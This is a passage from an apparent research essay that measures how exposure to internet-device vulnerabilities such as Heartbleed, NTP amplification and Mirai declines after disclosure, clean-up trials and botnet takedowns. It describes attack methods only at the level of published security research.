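Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, tested servers for a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it data to echo back. A vulnerable server did not check whether the data was as long as the sender declared. An attacker could send almost nothing, declare a length of up to 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. The researchers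 sent an empty request with a declared length of zero. Patched servers ignored it and vulnerable ones replied with only padding, so the test did not retrieve anyone's data.

The program recorded servers as safe when they took too long to respond, and the researchers estimated that this made between 6.5% and 10.5% of the results wrong.

Networks also block scanners. In Errata Security's *300k servers vulnerable to Heartbleed one month later* (2014), the number of encrypted web servers that responded fell from 28 million in April to 22 million in May, probably because some networks detected the May scan and blocked it before it finished. The number of vulnerable servers found fell from about 600,000 to 318,239. If the missing 6 million servers were as likely to be vulnerable as those that responded, a full count in May would have found about 405,000.

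As in the Mirai counts, the number of addresses is a poor estimate of the number of devices. In *Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla*, Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues studied 15 weekly scans for misconfigured time servers. The scans found nearly 2.2 million different addresses in total, but no more than 1.4 million in any one week. About half of the addresses appeared in only one scan, partly because owners fixed the servers and partly because home connections change address. Many addresses can also lead to the same machine, as Errata Security warned in a post that Zeus News reprinted.

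Outside scans miss most devices in homes. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), one subscriber listed the household equipment he controls by telnet, including a television, a Blu-ray player, two laser printers and two oscilloscopes. None of these requires a login, and he relies on restricted networks to protect them. An outside scan would not count them, but an attacker may still reach such devices. Censys describes a botnet called Kimwolf that reached devices behind home routers through residential proxies, which relay strangers' traffic through household connections.

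Some devices that answer a scan are honeypots and others are genuine but secure, so a count of reachable devices can be much higher than the number an attacker could take over. The Shadowserver Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that scans the internet and warns network owners, called its count of 17,100 installations of one business product "just a population assessment".

Because of these problems, different scanners can produce very different counts. In the week after the OpenSSL flaw became public, Errata Security counted about 600,000 vulnerable web servers, Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) counted nearly 1.8 million, and Durumeric and colleagues estimated 2 million. A trend from one scanner using the same method throughout is much more trustworthy than a comparison between two scanners.

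### Two million devices past end of life

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices*, looked for 894 models that D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear no longer supported. They searched ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, weekly from June 2020 to May 2021. The last search found 2,166,088 active devices, almost all routers or cameras.

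The total stayed level over those months, apart from a jump when the researchers added more models. New sales may have replaced some of the devices that owners threw away, since 40 of the unsupported D-Link models were still on sale on Amazon.

Nearly 300,000 devices had been without support for more than five years. One D-Link router, the DSL-2640B, accounted for 125,907 of them, more than seven years after its support ended. The researchers had no end-of-support dates for TP-Link's models, so the count excludes them and is probably too low.

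However, the overall total may be too high. For one D-Link camera model, ZoomEye listed 8,486 devices, while two other search engines listed 213 and 84. When the researchers contacted 500 of the 8,486, they could confirm only 118. Across the ten models they tested, their results imply that about 44% of ZoomEye's listings were correct. They later checked that listed addresses still responded, but a response doesn't prove that the same device is still there. If 44% held for the whole study, the true total would be about 940,000.

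Wang and colleagues examined flaws only in D-Link's products. They found 294 flaws, which affected 125 of D-Link's 433 unsupported models. Those 125 included most of the popular models, so 92% of the active D-Link devices (1,172,443 of 1,272,156) were models with at least one known flaw. The researchers confirmed the flaws in firmware and on devices they had bought. They didn't test other people's devices, some of which may have had a late patch.

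Of the 294 flaws, 182 became known after support had ended. Support for the DIR-600 router ended in December 2010, and researchers found 16 flaws in it between 2013 and 2019. D-Link patched some products after their end date, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues looked at six flaws that D-Link patched late and found 97 cases in which a model had one of them. D-Link had properly fixed 28 of these cases and had issued patches that attackers could get around for another 17.

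The study also estimated how much traffic an attacker could send from these devices. Flaws in 212,403 of them let an attacker run commands. The researchers measured the connection speeds of 8,636 of those, which totaled 2.79 terabits (2,790 gigabits) per second. They call this a minimum, but it implies about 330 megabits per second from each device, while the 145,000 devices in the 2016 attack on OVH averaged about 7. At that lower rate, the 8,636 devices would produce 60 gigabits per second, and all 212,403 could produce nearly 1,500.

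### Remote logins and fibre routers in 2026

More recent counts mostly cover exposed services rather than unsupported models. In 2026 Censys found 117,000 login pages for home fibre routers open to the internet. Owners use these pages to set up the router, and normally nobody outside the home should be able to reach them. Censys takes the number as a sign that many owners kept the factory settings. That is plausible, but finding a login page doesn't show which password it accepts.

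Telnet has become much less common since 2017, when Rudis and colleagues counted just under 10 million devices with its port open. In January 2026 Shadowserver counted about 800,000 telnet services, according to TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks*. TXOne Networks found 214,000 that month using the search engine Shodan. The 2017 count probably included open ports that weren't running telnet, so the fall is probably smaller than the difference between these counts.

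Many of the remaining services aren't on household devices. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found 278,472 telnet services on Cisco devices and 108,065 on Huawei devices, the highest counts among makers that could be identified. Cisco sells mainly to businesses and network operators, so organisations with professional staff can also leave old services running.

The exposure in these counts became more urgent in January 2026, when a flaw came to light in a widely used telnet program. It let an attacker log in with full control and no password. GreyNoise traces the flaw to a 2015 code change, so it already existed when Mirai was breaking into devices through telnet. It went undiscovered for almost a decade despite the attention telnet received after 2016. A unique password, the standard remedy for Mirai, would not have stopped an attacker who knew about the flaw.

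The apparent backbone filter that GreyNoise noticed that month also shows how a network change can distort a count. Telnet connections reaching GreyNoise's sensors fell from about 914,000 a day to 373,000. Connections from some home internet providers stopped, while those from Amazon's cloud rose 78%, presumably because they took other routes. A scanner whose traffic crossed the filter would have missed many devices that an attacker on a cloud server could still reach.

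### Time servers in 2014

The best-documented fast decline in exposure followed a wave of attacks that needed no infected devices. Time servers give other computers the correct time. Many also accepted monlist, a diagnostic command that returned a list of up to 600 computers that had recently contacted the server. An attacker could send this short command with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the server would send its long reply to the victim. According to Cloudflare's *Technical Details Behind a 400Gbps NTP Amplification DDoS Attack*, the reply could be 206 times as large as the request.

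Attackers took up the method in December 2013. Czyz and colleagues report that time-server traffic grew from about 0.001% of internet traffic in November 2013 to 1% in mid-February 2014. On 10 February, attackers used 4,529 servers to send roughly 400 gigabits per second to a single target.

By then, operators were already closing the servers. The weekly scans found 1,405,186 that answered the command on 10 January, 438,722 on 31 January and 123,673 on 7 March. The count then levelled off and was still 106,445 on 18 April. ARN reports that separate counts by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS fell from 432,120 in December to 21,156 in March. The two sets of counts differ widely in size, but both fell by more than 90%.

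Operators fixed monlist, the command that attackers were using, but often left a similar one alone. Attackers could abuse the version command, which returns a time server's software version, in the same way. Its typical reply was longer than the typical monlist reply, though the longest monlist replies were much longer. About 4.9 million servers answered the version command at the peak, and that number had fallen only 19% by April.

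Attackers also used the remaining servers more heavily. Czyz and colleagues found that the average server still open to monlist was sending victims about ten times as many packets as before. The repairs did make the typical attack smaller, but they helped much less than the fall of more than 90% in the number of servers would suggest.

### Heartbleed in 2014 and NetScaler in 2025

The OpenSSL flaw known as Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014. Between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable then, according to Durumeric and colleagues. Two days later 11% were, and none of the top 100 sites was still vulnerable.

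Less popular servers took longer to patch. Among all encrypted web servers, the vulnerable share fell from 6.0% on 9 April to 1.9% on 4 June. Nearly half of that drop came within one day, 22–23 April, when a few hosting companies patched their machines. A few companies could have such a large effect because ten networks contained 57% of the vulnerable servers on 9 April.

Even after a site was patched, anyone who had stolen its secret key could still impersonate it until it replaced its certificate, the file that proves its identity. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. A scan for the flaw would have counted all the patched sites as repaired.

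Heartbleed fits poorly with the claim that smaller attacks harden society, because people repaired the flaw quickly without first suffering much harm. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign that anyone had exploited it before it was announced, though attacks began less than a day later. A convincing warning about a serious flaw can evidently be as effective as an incident at prompting repairs.

Repairs were just as quick in a smaller case in August 2025. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that companies use to manage web traffic and let staff connect from home. The Shadowserver Foundation (2025) found 28,200 unpatched systems on 26 August and 12,400 three days later.

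### How a fast start leaves a long tail

The table compares these cases by half-life, the time a count takes to halve at a steady rate. If a count falls from N₀ to N₁ in *t* days, its half-life is t × ln 2 / ln(N₀/N₁). The longest half-lives are rough, because a small counting error changes them a lot.

| Weak systems | Period | Change | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, million most popular sites | 7–9 April 2014 | 24–55% to 11% | 1–2 days |
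| NetScaler systems | 26–29 August 2025 | 28,200 to 12,400 | 2.5 days |
| Time servers | 10 January–7 March 2014 | 1,405,186 to 123,673 | 16 days |
| Heartbleed, all encrypted web servers | 9 April–4 June 2014 | 6.0% to 1.9% | 34 days |
| Time servers | 7 March–18 April 2014 | 123,673 to 106,445 | 194 days |
| Time servers | April 2014–2025 | 106,445 to a few thousand | 2–3 years |
| Heartbleed, all services | November 2015–January 2017 | 238,000 to about 200,000 | About 4.5 years |
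| End-of-life devices | June 2020–May 2021 | No steady decline | None |

On 18 April 2014, there were more than five times as many time servers as the roughly 20,000 that would have remained if their number had kept halving every 16 days from March.

The curve makes more sense as a mixture of two groups. Suppose that 110,000 of the servers belonged to people who were doing almost nothing, and that the other 1,295,000 halved every 10.5 days. After *t* days, the total would be:

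N(t) = 110,000 + 1,295,000 × 2^(−t/10.5)

The formula gives about 239,000 for 14 February and 161,000 for 28 February, compared with scan counts of 235,370 and 159,629. It stays within about 15% of every weekly count from 24 January onwards. This shows how a count can fall steeply for two months even if one server in thirteen is hardly improving. It doesn't prove that there were exactly two groups, because a formula with two numbers chosen to suit the data should fit fairly well.

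Exposure to Heartbleed followed the same pattern, falling sharply in the first month and slowly after that. Errata Security's *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later* (2014) reported 309,197 vulnerable systems in June, barely fewer than in May. It concluded that people had stopped even trying to patch, and predicted a slow decline over the next decade as old systems were replaced. Later counts through January 2017 are consistent with that prediction. Paganini's *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (2017) reports that Shodan found 238,000 in November 2015 and about 200,000 in January 2017.

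Time servers have done better in the long run. Kristoff (2025) writes in *NTP Security* that researchers now count the vulnerable ones in "the mere thousands". New software helped. NCSC Ireland's *Internet Accessible NTP Monitor* says newer versions of the main time-server program have the abused feature switched off, so replacing an old server usually removes the weakness.

But a few thousand servers can be enough for a large attack. One in February 2014 used 4,529. In part of 2025, Kristoff's company, Netscout, recorded more than 45,000 attack alerts involving time servers, though some of those attacks may have been ordinary floods that only looked like replies from time servers.

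### Windows computers after WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that spread in 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing and locked people's files for ransom. A researcher triggered a kill switch in the worm, which stopped it from locking files but not from spreading. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, he says that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers. In 2026 he wrote that anyone who puts a decoy computer online will still see WannaCry trying to infect it.

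Some infected machines must therefore still be running nine years later, but he doesn't say how many, so his account can't be used to estimate a half-life. The kill switch may be partly responsible. It keeps the malware from locking files, which would force owners to act, and they may never notice that their computers are attacking strangers.

BlueKeep, a Windows flaw made public in 2019, lets an attacker take over a computer through its remote-control service. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* shows that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet fell markedly over 12 months, but more than 240,000 remained. That is a lot for a famous flaw in Windows, given Microsoft's excellent update systems.

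### What the fast declines had in common

Exposure fell fastest where a few organisations each ran many of the weak machines. The clearest example is the single-day drop in exposure to Heartbleed. Time servers followed the same pattern. In January 2014, each block of network addresses with vulnerable time servers contained 22 of them on average, which suggests that one team often looked after many. By April, the number of vulnerable servers had fallen 92%, but the number of blocks with at least one had fallen only 55%, so the average was down to four.

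Having many vulnerable domains on a few servers makes exposure easier to reduce only if the people who run those servers act. In Austria, CERT.at (2017) found that a single web server accounted for about half of the website domains still affected by Heartbleed. Three mail servers, which belonged to a small internet provider, a public relations agency and a private individual, accounted for half of the affected mail domains. Repairing these four servers would have roughly halved both lists, but nobody had done so nearly three years after Heartbleed was announced.

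Household ownership seems to matter less than one might expect. Between January and April 2014, the number of vulnerable time servers on home connections fell by 86%, compared with 94% for the rest. Home connections' share of vulnerable time servers therefore rose from 18.5% to 33.5%, which Czyz and colleagues take as a sign that professionals were more likely to fix theirs. The fall on home connections is more likely to have come from internet providers blocking the requests, as providers later blocked telnet after Mirai, than from thousands of householders reconfiguring their time servers.

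Attackers can abuse open DNS resolvers, which look up website addresses for anyone who asks, in almost the same way as time servers. The group that scanned for time servers had also been counting these resolvers for about a year, starting from as many as 33.9 million, and their number had hardly fallen. Many were home routers and similar equipment. Providers can't block all lookups, because customers need them, and updating the equipment is harder than changing a setting on a server. Household devices can therefore disappear from scans quickly if someone upstream can shield them, but otherwise they tend to remain.

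None of the fast declines shows that automatic updates are necessary, since administrators did much of the work by hand. Automatic updates probably matter more in homes, where even a determined owner may be unable to fix a device manually. Wang and colleagues bought a discontinued D-Link router and found that two of the official firmware files wouldn't install. One apparently failed because D-Link had posted the file for a different version of the hardware.

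Exposure depends on whether the maker still issues fixes or somebody can remove the danger without one, not just on whether the maker is still in business. D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear were all in business throughout the 2021 study, yet the number of unsupported devices stayed level. Operators could protect a time server by changing a setting or filtering requests, but a router with a flaw in its own settings page usually needs new firmware, as does a product built around the abandoned web server Boa.

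The quick repair of time servers is also a problem for the externality argument, which predicts slow repair when the damage falls on strangers. Most victims of these attacks were other people, yet operators closed over a million servers in two months. Part of the reason is that the attacks also filled the operators' own networks with traffic. Experts told Czyz and colleagues that this had probably made operators keener to act.

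Telling operators about the problem probably also helped. Cloudflare published a list of the networks used in the February attack and later reported that more than 75% of the servers involved were no longer vulnerable after a week and a half. Worldwide, the number of vulnerable servers fell by only about half in the two weeks from 7 February. Some of the listed servers may have been offline, and attackers may have picked servers whose operators were easier to reach. But Durumeric and colleagues got a similar result from a controlled experiment with Heartbleed. They warned some operators before others, and those warned first were 47% more likely to patch.

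Warnings and embarrassment work on organisations that a researcher can name and contact. Usually only the internet provider can identify the owner of an eight-year-old camera, and one camera adds too little traffic to cause the provider much trouble until an attacker uses thousands at once.

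## Cleaning infected devices and taking down botnets

A European internet provider with several million customers agreed to vary how it warned people about Mirai infections. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured which customers got rid of the malware.

### Quarantining customers

The provider learned of infections from daily reports by the Shadowserver Foundation. It could then move a customer's connection into a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 websites, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Anyone who opened a browser saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost that option after two quarantines in 30 days.

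Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They compared these groups with 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier using an older notice, and with two networks where the provider sent no warnings. Customers counted as clean only if the infection was gone within 14 days and no sensor saw it again in the following 21.

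| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, new notice (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No message (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no message | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no message | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

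Email made no measurable difference. Quarantine helped, but the groups were so small that its true advantage over sending no notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points.

Restarts help explain the control group's high rate, since any restart removes Mirai and 37% of that group's infections disappeared within an hour. Business customers probably restart their equipment less often, which would explain their lower rate.

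Of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only five showed signs of infection at any time in the next five months. This is surprising because a restart doesn't change a device's password, so the device should be infected again almost at once. In the laboratory, the researchers infected seven devices, restarted them and put them back online. Six were infected with Mirai again within 48 minutes, including a router in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, wasn't reinfected because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

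Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this difference. Some customers may have left the device unplugged, or reset their router and so closed the path that exposed the device. But most of the control group, who had received no instructions, also stayed clean for at least three weeks.

Interviews with 76 customers suggest that owners can act even when they misunderstand the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. Around 40% disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Of the 60 people who remembered reading the notice, 23 said they had reset a device, 22 had disconnected one and 22 had changed a password, and only one mentioned updating firmware. Disconnecting a weak device takes it off the internet only until someone reconnects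 it.

Quarantine is expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called its help desk, some couldn't work while they were cut off, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Quarantine mostly benefits strangers, so Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt it without some legal duty. Its coverage is also limited, because on a typical day the Shadowserver reports included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that a network telescope detected on the provider's network, although they would have included more over several months.

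A second randomised trial, in the Netherlands in 2019, looked at what owners do with the advice. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, studied 177 customers and interviewed 95 of them. The notice listed five steps:

1. Identify the connected devices in the home.
2. Change their passwords.
3. Restart them.
4. Reset the router to its factory settings.
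5. Change the router's password.

Of the 50 notified customers the researchers interviewed, 92% took at least one of the five steps, but only 24% took all five. Forty-three of the 50 (86%) got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of 45 (51%) in the control group. This control group did worse than the one in the earlier trial, perhaps because the researchers now counted any suspicious scanning from a customer's address as an infection, even if it didn't look like Mirai.

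Quarantined customers acted mostly to get their internet back. Only 22% of the notified customers gave the safety of the internet as a reason without also mentioning their own connection, which is roughly what one would expect from the externality argument. But eight customers in the control group had installed a software update without being warned. Many of the infected devices were small hobby computers running Domoticz, a home automation program with a newly discovered flaw, and its developers had released a fix in May. Hobbyists are not typical owners, but they repaired their devices once a fix existed.

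Both trials involved malware that restarting the device removes. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall as criminals learned to make infections permanent, and cited an early example from 2018.

### Six years of Conficker

Conficker is a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008 and survives a restart. Defenders took control of the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions, a technique called sinkholing. The machines stayed infected, but the defenders could now count them as they connected. The criminals abandoned the botnet, so its later decline shows how quickly owners clean infected machines when nobody is adding more to the botnet.

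Clean-up was very slow. According to *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing. An industry working group had put the number at more than five million in early 2011. If the two counts are comparable, the number halved about every 21 months, far slower than the first phase of any of the fast repairs seen in internet scans. Softpedia quotes the researchers as saying that clean-up "seems even slower than the replacement of machines running Windows XP", so waiting for people to buy new computers might have worked as well.

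Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, had set up programmes to help people clean their computers. The researchers compared clean-up rates across countries and found that these programmes "have had no visible impact", The Register (2015) reported. A country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation. The researchers urged software makers to let even pirated copies update automatically.

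These results are compatible with the Dutch trials. A national programme can offer advice and tools, but a provider can cut off a household until someone deals with the problem. Rodríguez and colleagues similarly read the Conficker study as a reason to get providers to act. The slow decline in infections is more worrying for cameras, because a mostly unattended Windows computer in 2015 had better repair tools than an old camera does now.

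### The takedowns of August 2025 and March 2026

In a takedown, police seize the servers and domains that control a botnet. The infected devices lose contact with their operator but keep the flaws that let the operator in. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) says that past operations have had mixed success and that few studies follow what the operators do next.

In August 2025, American authorities took down RapperBot, a botnet consisting largely of hacked video recorders. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that other botnets took over RapperBot's devices and used them in new attacks within days. *The $30 Trojan horse*, a set of slides by Nokia researcher Meyer (2026), identifies the main beneficiary as Aisuru, a descendant of the Mirai botnet made up of routers, cameras and recorders.

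Kimwolf, which appeared late that year and probably shared operators with Aisuru, infected devices that Mirai could not have reached, mainly cheap Android TV boxes behind home routers. Many of these boxes run residential proxy software, which relays strangers' traffic. Sometimes the seller installs this software at the factory, and sometimes it comes hidden in an app.

The attacker bought access to a proxy service and used it to make a box connect to a domain name. The name pointed to 0.0.0.0, an address that a device treats as itself, so the box connected to its own internal services. One of these was the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which lets developers control an Android device. ADB required no password on these boxes, so the attacker could use it to install the botnet's software. A home router doesn't prevent this attack because the box itself opens the connection to the proxy service.

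On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Court documents attribute over 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid and 25,000 to Kimwolf. American investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the people running the botnets. In May, the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man accused of administering Kimwolf.

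The department said it aimed to prevent further infections and to limit or end the botnets' attacks. It announced no plan to clean or repair the three million devices.

Censys checked Aisuru's control servers using ThreatFox, a public database of suspicious addresses submitted by security researchers. Only 9% of the reported addresses were still active after the takedown, but within four months the total number of known Aisuru servers was more than double what it had been before the takedown.

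The first figure is probably the better guide. A public database grows when more people look for servers, and people tend to look more after a famous takedown. Nokia published a detailed technical report on these botnets on 20 March, which would have made their servers easier to recognise. Contributors also make mistakes, as Censys warns. An operator who expects another raid might also spread the same number of devices over more servers. The doubling therefore shows that someone was rebuilding, but not that Aisuru had twice as many devices.

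Nokia, which helped with the takedown, measured the attacking devices more directly. Its *One year later* (2026) reports that Kimwolf is no longer active and that more than 20 smaller botnets have replaced it. The number of devices attacking each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

Perhaps half of this increase came before the takedown or around the same time, and the rest afterwards, although Censys gives these numbers in its account of what followed the takedown. Nokia says the increase happened "over the last year", meaning from mid-2025 to June 2026. Meyer's first slides, which he finished in late March at the earliest, give 5 million, and a later set, *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), gives 8 million. Some of the new botnets were already forming in March, as other criminals copied the proxy trick.

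The counts are uncertain. For Aisuru in 2025, Meyer estimated 300,000 to 500,000 devices, while Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025), in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated 1 to 4 million. Nokia also sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a growing threat. But it reported that the problem grew after a takedown it took part in, which a company trying to exaggerate its success would be unlikely to do.

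The takedown did weaken individual attackers. According to Nokia, the successor botnets compete for the same devices, and the typical attack now uses 20,000 to 30,000 of them instead of hundreds of thousands. The American share of the attack traffic fell and Brazil's rose. Cloudflare (2026), which sees different traffic, also found that Brazil overtook the United States as a source of attacks in the first half of the year. But the disruption of IPIDEA, a residential proxy service, may have caused some of this shift, since Nokia credits it in a caption in its post.

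Censys also counted devices that exposed ADB to the internet. The number dropped by more than 500 just after the takedown and has since returned to about its level of a year earlier. This is weak evidence about Kimwolf in either direction, because 500 is tiny compared with the three million infected devices, most of which sit behind routers, where an outside scan can't see them.

Some proxy companies fixed the flaw that Kimwolf used, which protected many boxes without their owners doing anything. But Nokia says most of the infected devices remain infected because attackers had already installed their own backdoors.

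Blocking a botnet's commands inside a provider's network seems to work faster. On 7 May 2026, a Latin American provider started filtering traffic to known control servers, and the attack traffic leaving its network immediately fell by around a terabit per second. But the devices stay infected, and the provider has to constantly update the filter as operators move their servers. Seizing domains may also become less useful. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) describes a botnet that stores the addresses of its control servers on the Ethereum blockchain, where police can't delete them.

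### Removing malware from routers that states use

In a few cases, American authorities have gone further and changed the infected devices. Most of these operations involved routers that foreign governments' hackers used to hide where their traffic came from.

In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon was using. The vast majority were Cisco and Netgear models past end of life, so their makers no longer issued security fixes that could protect them permanently. The FBI also blocked the routers' contact with the rest of the botnet, but the Justice Department acknowledged that restarting a router would remove the block and leave the router open to reinfection.

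A month later, the FBI cleaned hundreds of Ubiquiti routers that Russian military intelligence was using. Criminals had used default passwords to install a botnet program called Moobot on the routers, and the Russian officers then used Moobot to install their own tools. The FBI deleted the malicious files and changed the firewall settings to block remote logins. A factory reset would bring back both the remote access and the default password.

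The attackers tried to rebuild. The network company Lumen saw Volt Typhoon's operators attempt to reinfect routers within days of the FBI's operation, largely without success. But in November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was again building a botnet from old Cisco and Netgear routers. Trend Micro found that criminals had moved some of Moobot's devices to new servers by early February 2024. In September 2024, the FBI disabled the malware on a much larger Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The FBI's director said the operators tried to move their devices to new servers and then abandoned the network.

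These operations cleaned devices without their owners' help, which neither emailing owners nor an ordinary takedown can do. They also reached old equipment that device laws don't cover. However, they left the original weakness in place, and a court can authorise changes only to devices in its jurisdiction. In 2018, the FBI had to ask owners to restart their routers to counter VPNFilter, malware that had infected routers worldwide.

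The authorities acted against Volt Typhoon without waiting for an outage, as they did with the later router restrictions. The government could have made the routers safer by paying to replace them. Hundreds of new routers would have cost very little compared with an FBI investigation, but replacing 200,000 devices around the world would have been much harder.

### Larger attacks and the capacity to absorb them

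Record attacks have become about 50 times as large since 2016. The table gives the largest figures companies have published for several points in that period. The last figure comes from Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*.

| Date | Peak size, terabits per second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 (Krebs's site) | 0.62 | Akamai |
| September 2016 (OVH) | About 1 | OVH |
| February 2025 | 6.5 | Nokia |
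| September 2025 | 22 | Cloudflare |
| October 2025 | 33 | Nokia |
| October–December 2025 | 31.4 | Cloudflare |

From the attack on Krebs to the 31.4-terabit attack, the record attack size doubled roughly every 20 months. Nearly all of the growth since 2024 came within one year, and Nokia reported in June 2026 that record-breaking attacks had become less frequent.

Attacks have grown partly because there are more infected devices and partly because each device can send more traffic. According to Meyer's slides, the average connection speed of North American devices in botnets rose from 275 megabits per second in spring 2024 to 482 a year later, as providers sold faster upload speeds. Drifter, one of the botnets that appeared in March 2026, sent 2.6 terabits per second from 80,000 devices, or about 33 megabits per second each. The devices that attacked OVH in 2016 averaged about 7. Drifter's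 attack was more than twice as large, with little more than half as many devices.

Cloudflare's 2026 counts show that it is hard to measure a takedown's effect from attack data. The quarterly totals come from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

| 2026 | All network-layer attacks | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.0 million | 130 |
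| April–June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July–September | 18.2 million | 251 |

The number of very large attacks rose sixfold in the quarter after the takedown, then fell by 69%. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests the fall may reflect the police action in March. But a delay of more than three months is odd. Another possible explanation is that attackers briefly favoured CLDAP, a reflection method that bounces traffic off badly configured business servers, much as the 2014 attacks used time servers. CLDAP attacks rose by 580% in the second quarter and almost vanished in the third. If many of the largest attacks used CLDAP, both the rise and the fall may have had little to do with infected cameras.

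Other companies saw different trends. *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Netscout recorded a 1,286% rise in attacks above one terabit per second or one billion packets per second. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the German company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks in Europe in the first half of the year, but the largest were more intense than ever. Each company mostly counts attacks on its own customers, so none of these trends describes the whole internet.

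Protection has grown too. The company shielding Krebs's site in 2016 couldn't cope with the attack, but Cloudflare now automatically stops hundreds of larger ones every quarter. Cloudflare says its network has a capacity of 500 terabits per second, around 16 times the largest attack it has reported. Kerner (2026), in *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*, reports that Netscout increased the capacity of its filtering service from 15 to 33 terabits per second in 2026, which only just matches the record.

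These capacities provide less protection than their size suggests. Cloudflare's is spread over more than 330 cities, and an attack may concentrate on a few of them. Akamai, which also sells protection, warns that attacks above 30 terabits can overwhelm even high-capacity services. A victim without protection is no safer than in 2016. Cloudflare reports that 98% of attacks in the third quarter stayed below 1 gigabit per second, which is still "more than enough to overwhelm a server or website".

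Attacks now also harm the providers whose customers own the infected devices. Meyer describes attack traffic that congested providers' links and crashed the equipment that lets many homes share one internet address, cutting off customers who had no infected devices. Harm to their own service gives providers a much better reason to act than a distant victim's complaint, as it did for the operators of time servers in 2014.

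### Regrowth and saturation

Together, the experiments and takedowns test the saturation argument fairly well. If every device worth having is already infected or patched, we would expect criminals to quickly retake any weak device that becomes free.

Devices are often infected again after a clean-up or takedown. The laboratory devices were reinfected within minutes, and RapperBot's former devices were attacking new targets within days. Rodríguez and colleagues also found signs of competing malware in some homes, which reduced the chance of a successful clean-up by 54%. The main evidence against frequent reinfection is the low rate among the Dutch provider's customers, but their devices may just have been unplugged or no longer exposed.

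Kimwolf is harder to reconcile with saturation. Millions of TV boxes were valuable to attackers and ran a service that gave full control without a password, yet most were not in DDoS botnets until someone found a way past the router. Nokia estimates that attackers could use 100 to 200 million home devices in this way. Even 9 million attacking devices a day would be less than a tenth of that. The estimate is very rough, and one could reply that proxy companies already control many of these devices. But those companies had evidently not kept other intruders out, and nobody had patched the devices.

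Saturation therefore seems to apply to one method of attack at a time. Once a method is public, many criminals adopt it and divide the devices among themselves, as Kimwolf's successors have done. A new method then lets criminals infect devices that the old ones couldn't reach. Old methods also remain in use. In Pogorelec (2026), *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, the security company Zscaler reports blocking attempts to use a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, and identifies 92.9% of the distinct malware files it saw as Mirai. Attackers are evidently still looking for these old routers, though the attempts don't prove that any still work.

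The first intruder on a device could protect it by locking out everyone else, but this keeps out only weaker rivals, and often only until the device restarts. Mirai closes telnet after it gets in, and Kerner reports that botnet operators now use AI to protect hijacked devices from their rivals. But Russian military intelligence got into the Ubiquiti routers through malware that criminals had already installed.

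## Attacks and failures with physical effects

If the externality argument is right, cars and water pumps should be repaired faster and more widely than cameras, because a hacked car or pump harms the people who depend on it rather than strangers. In the table, "controller" means a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors.

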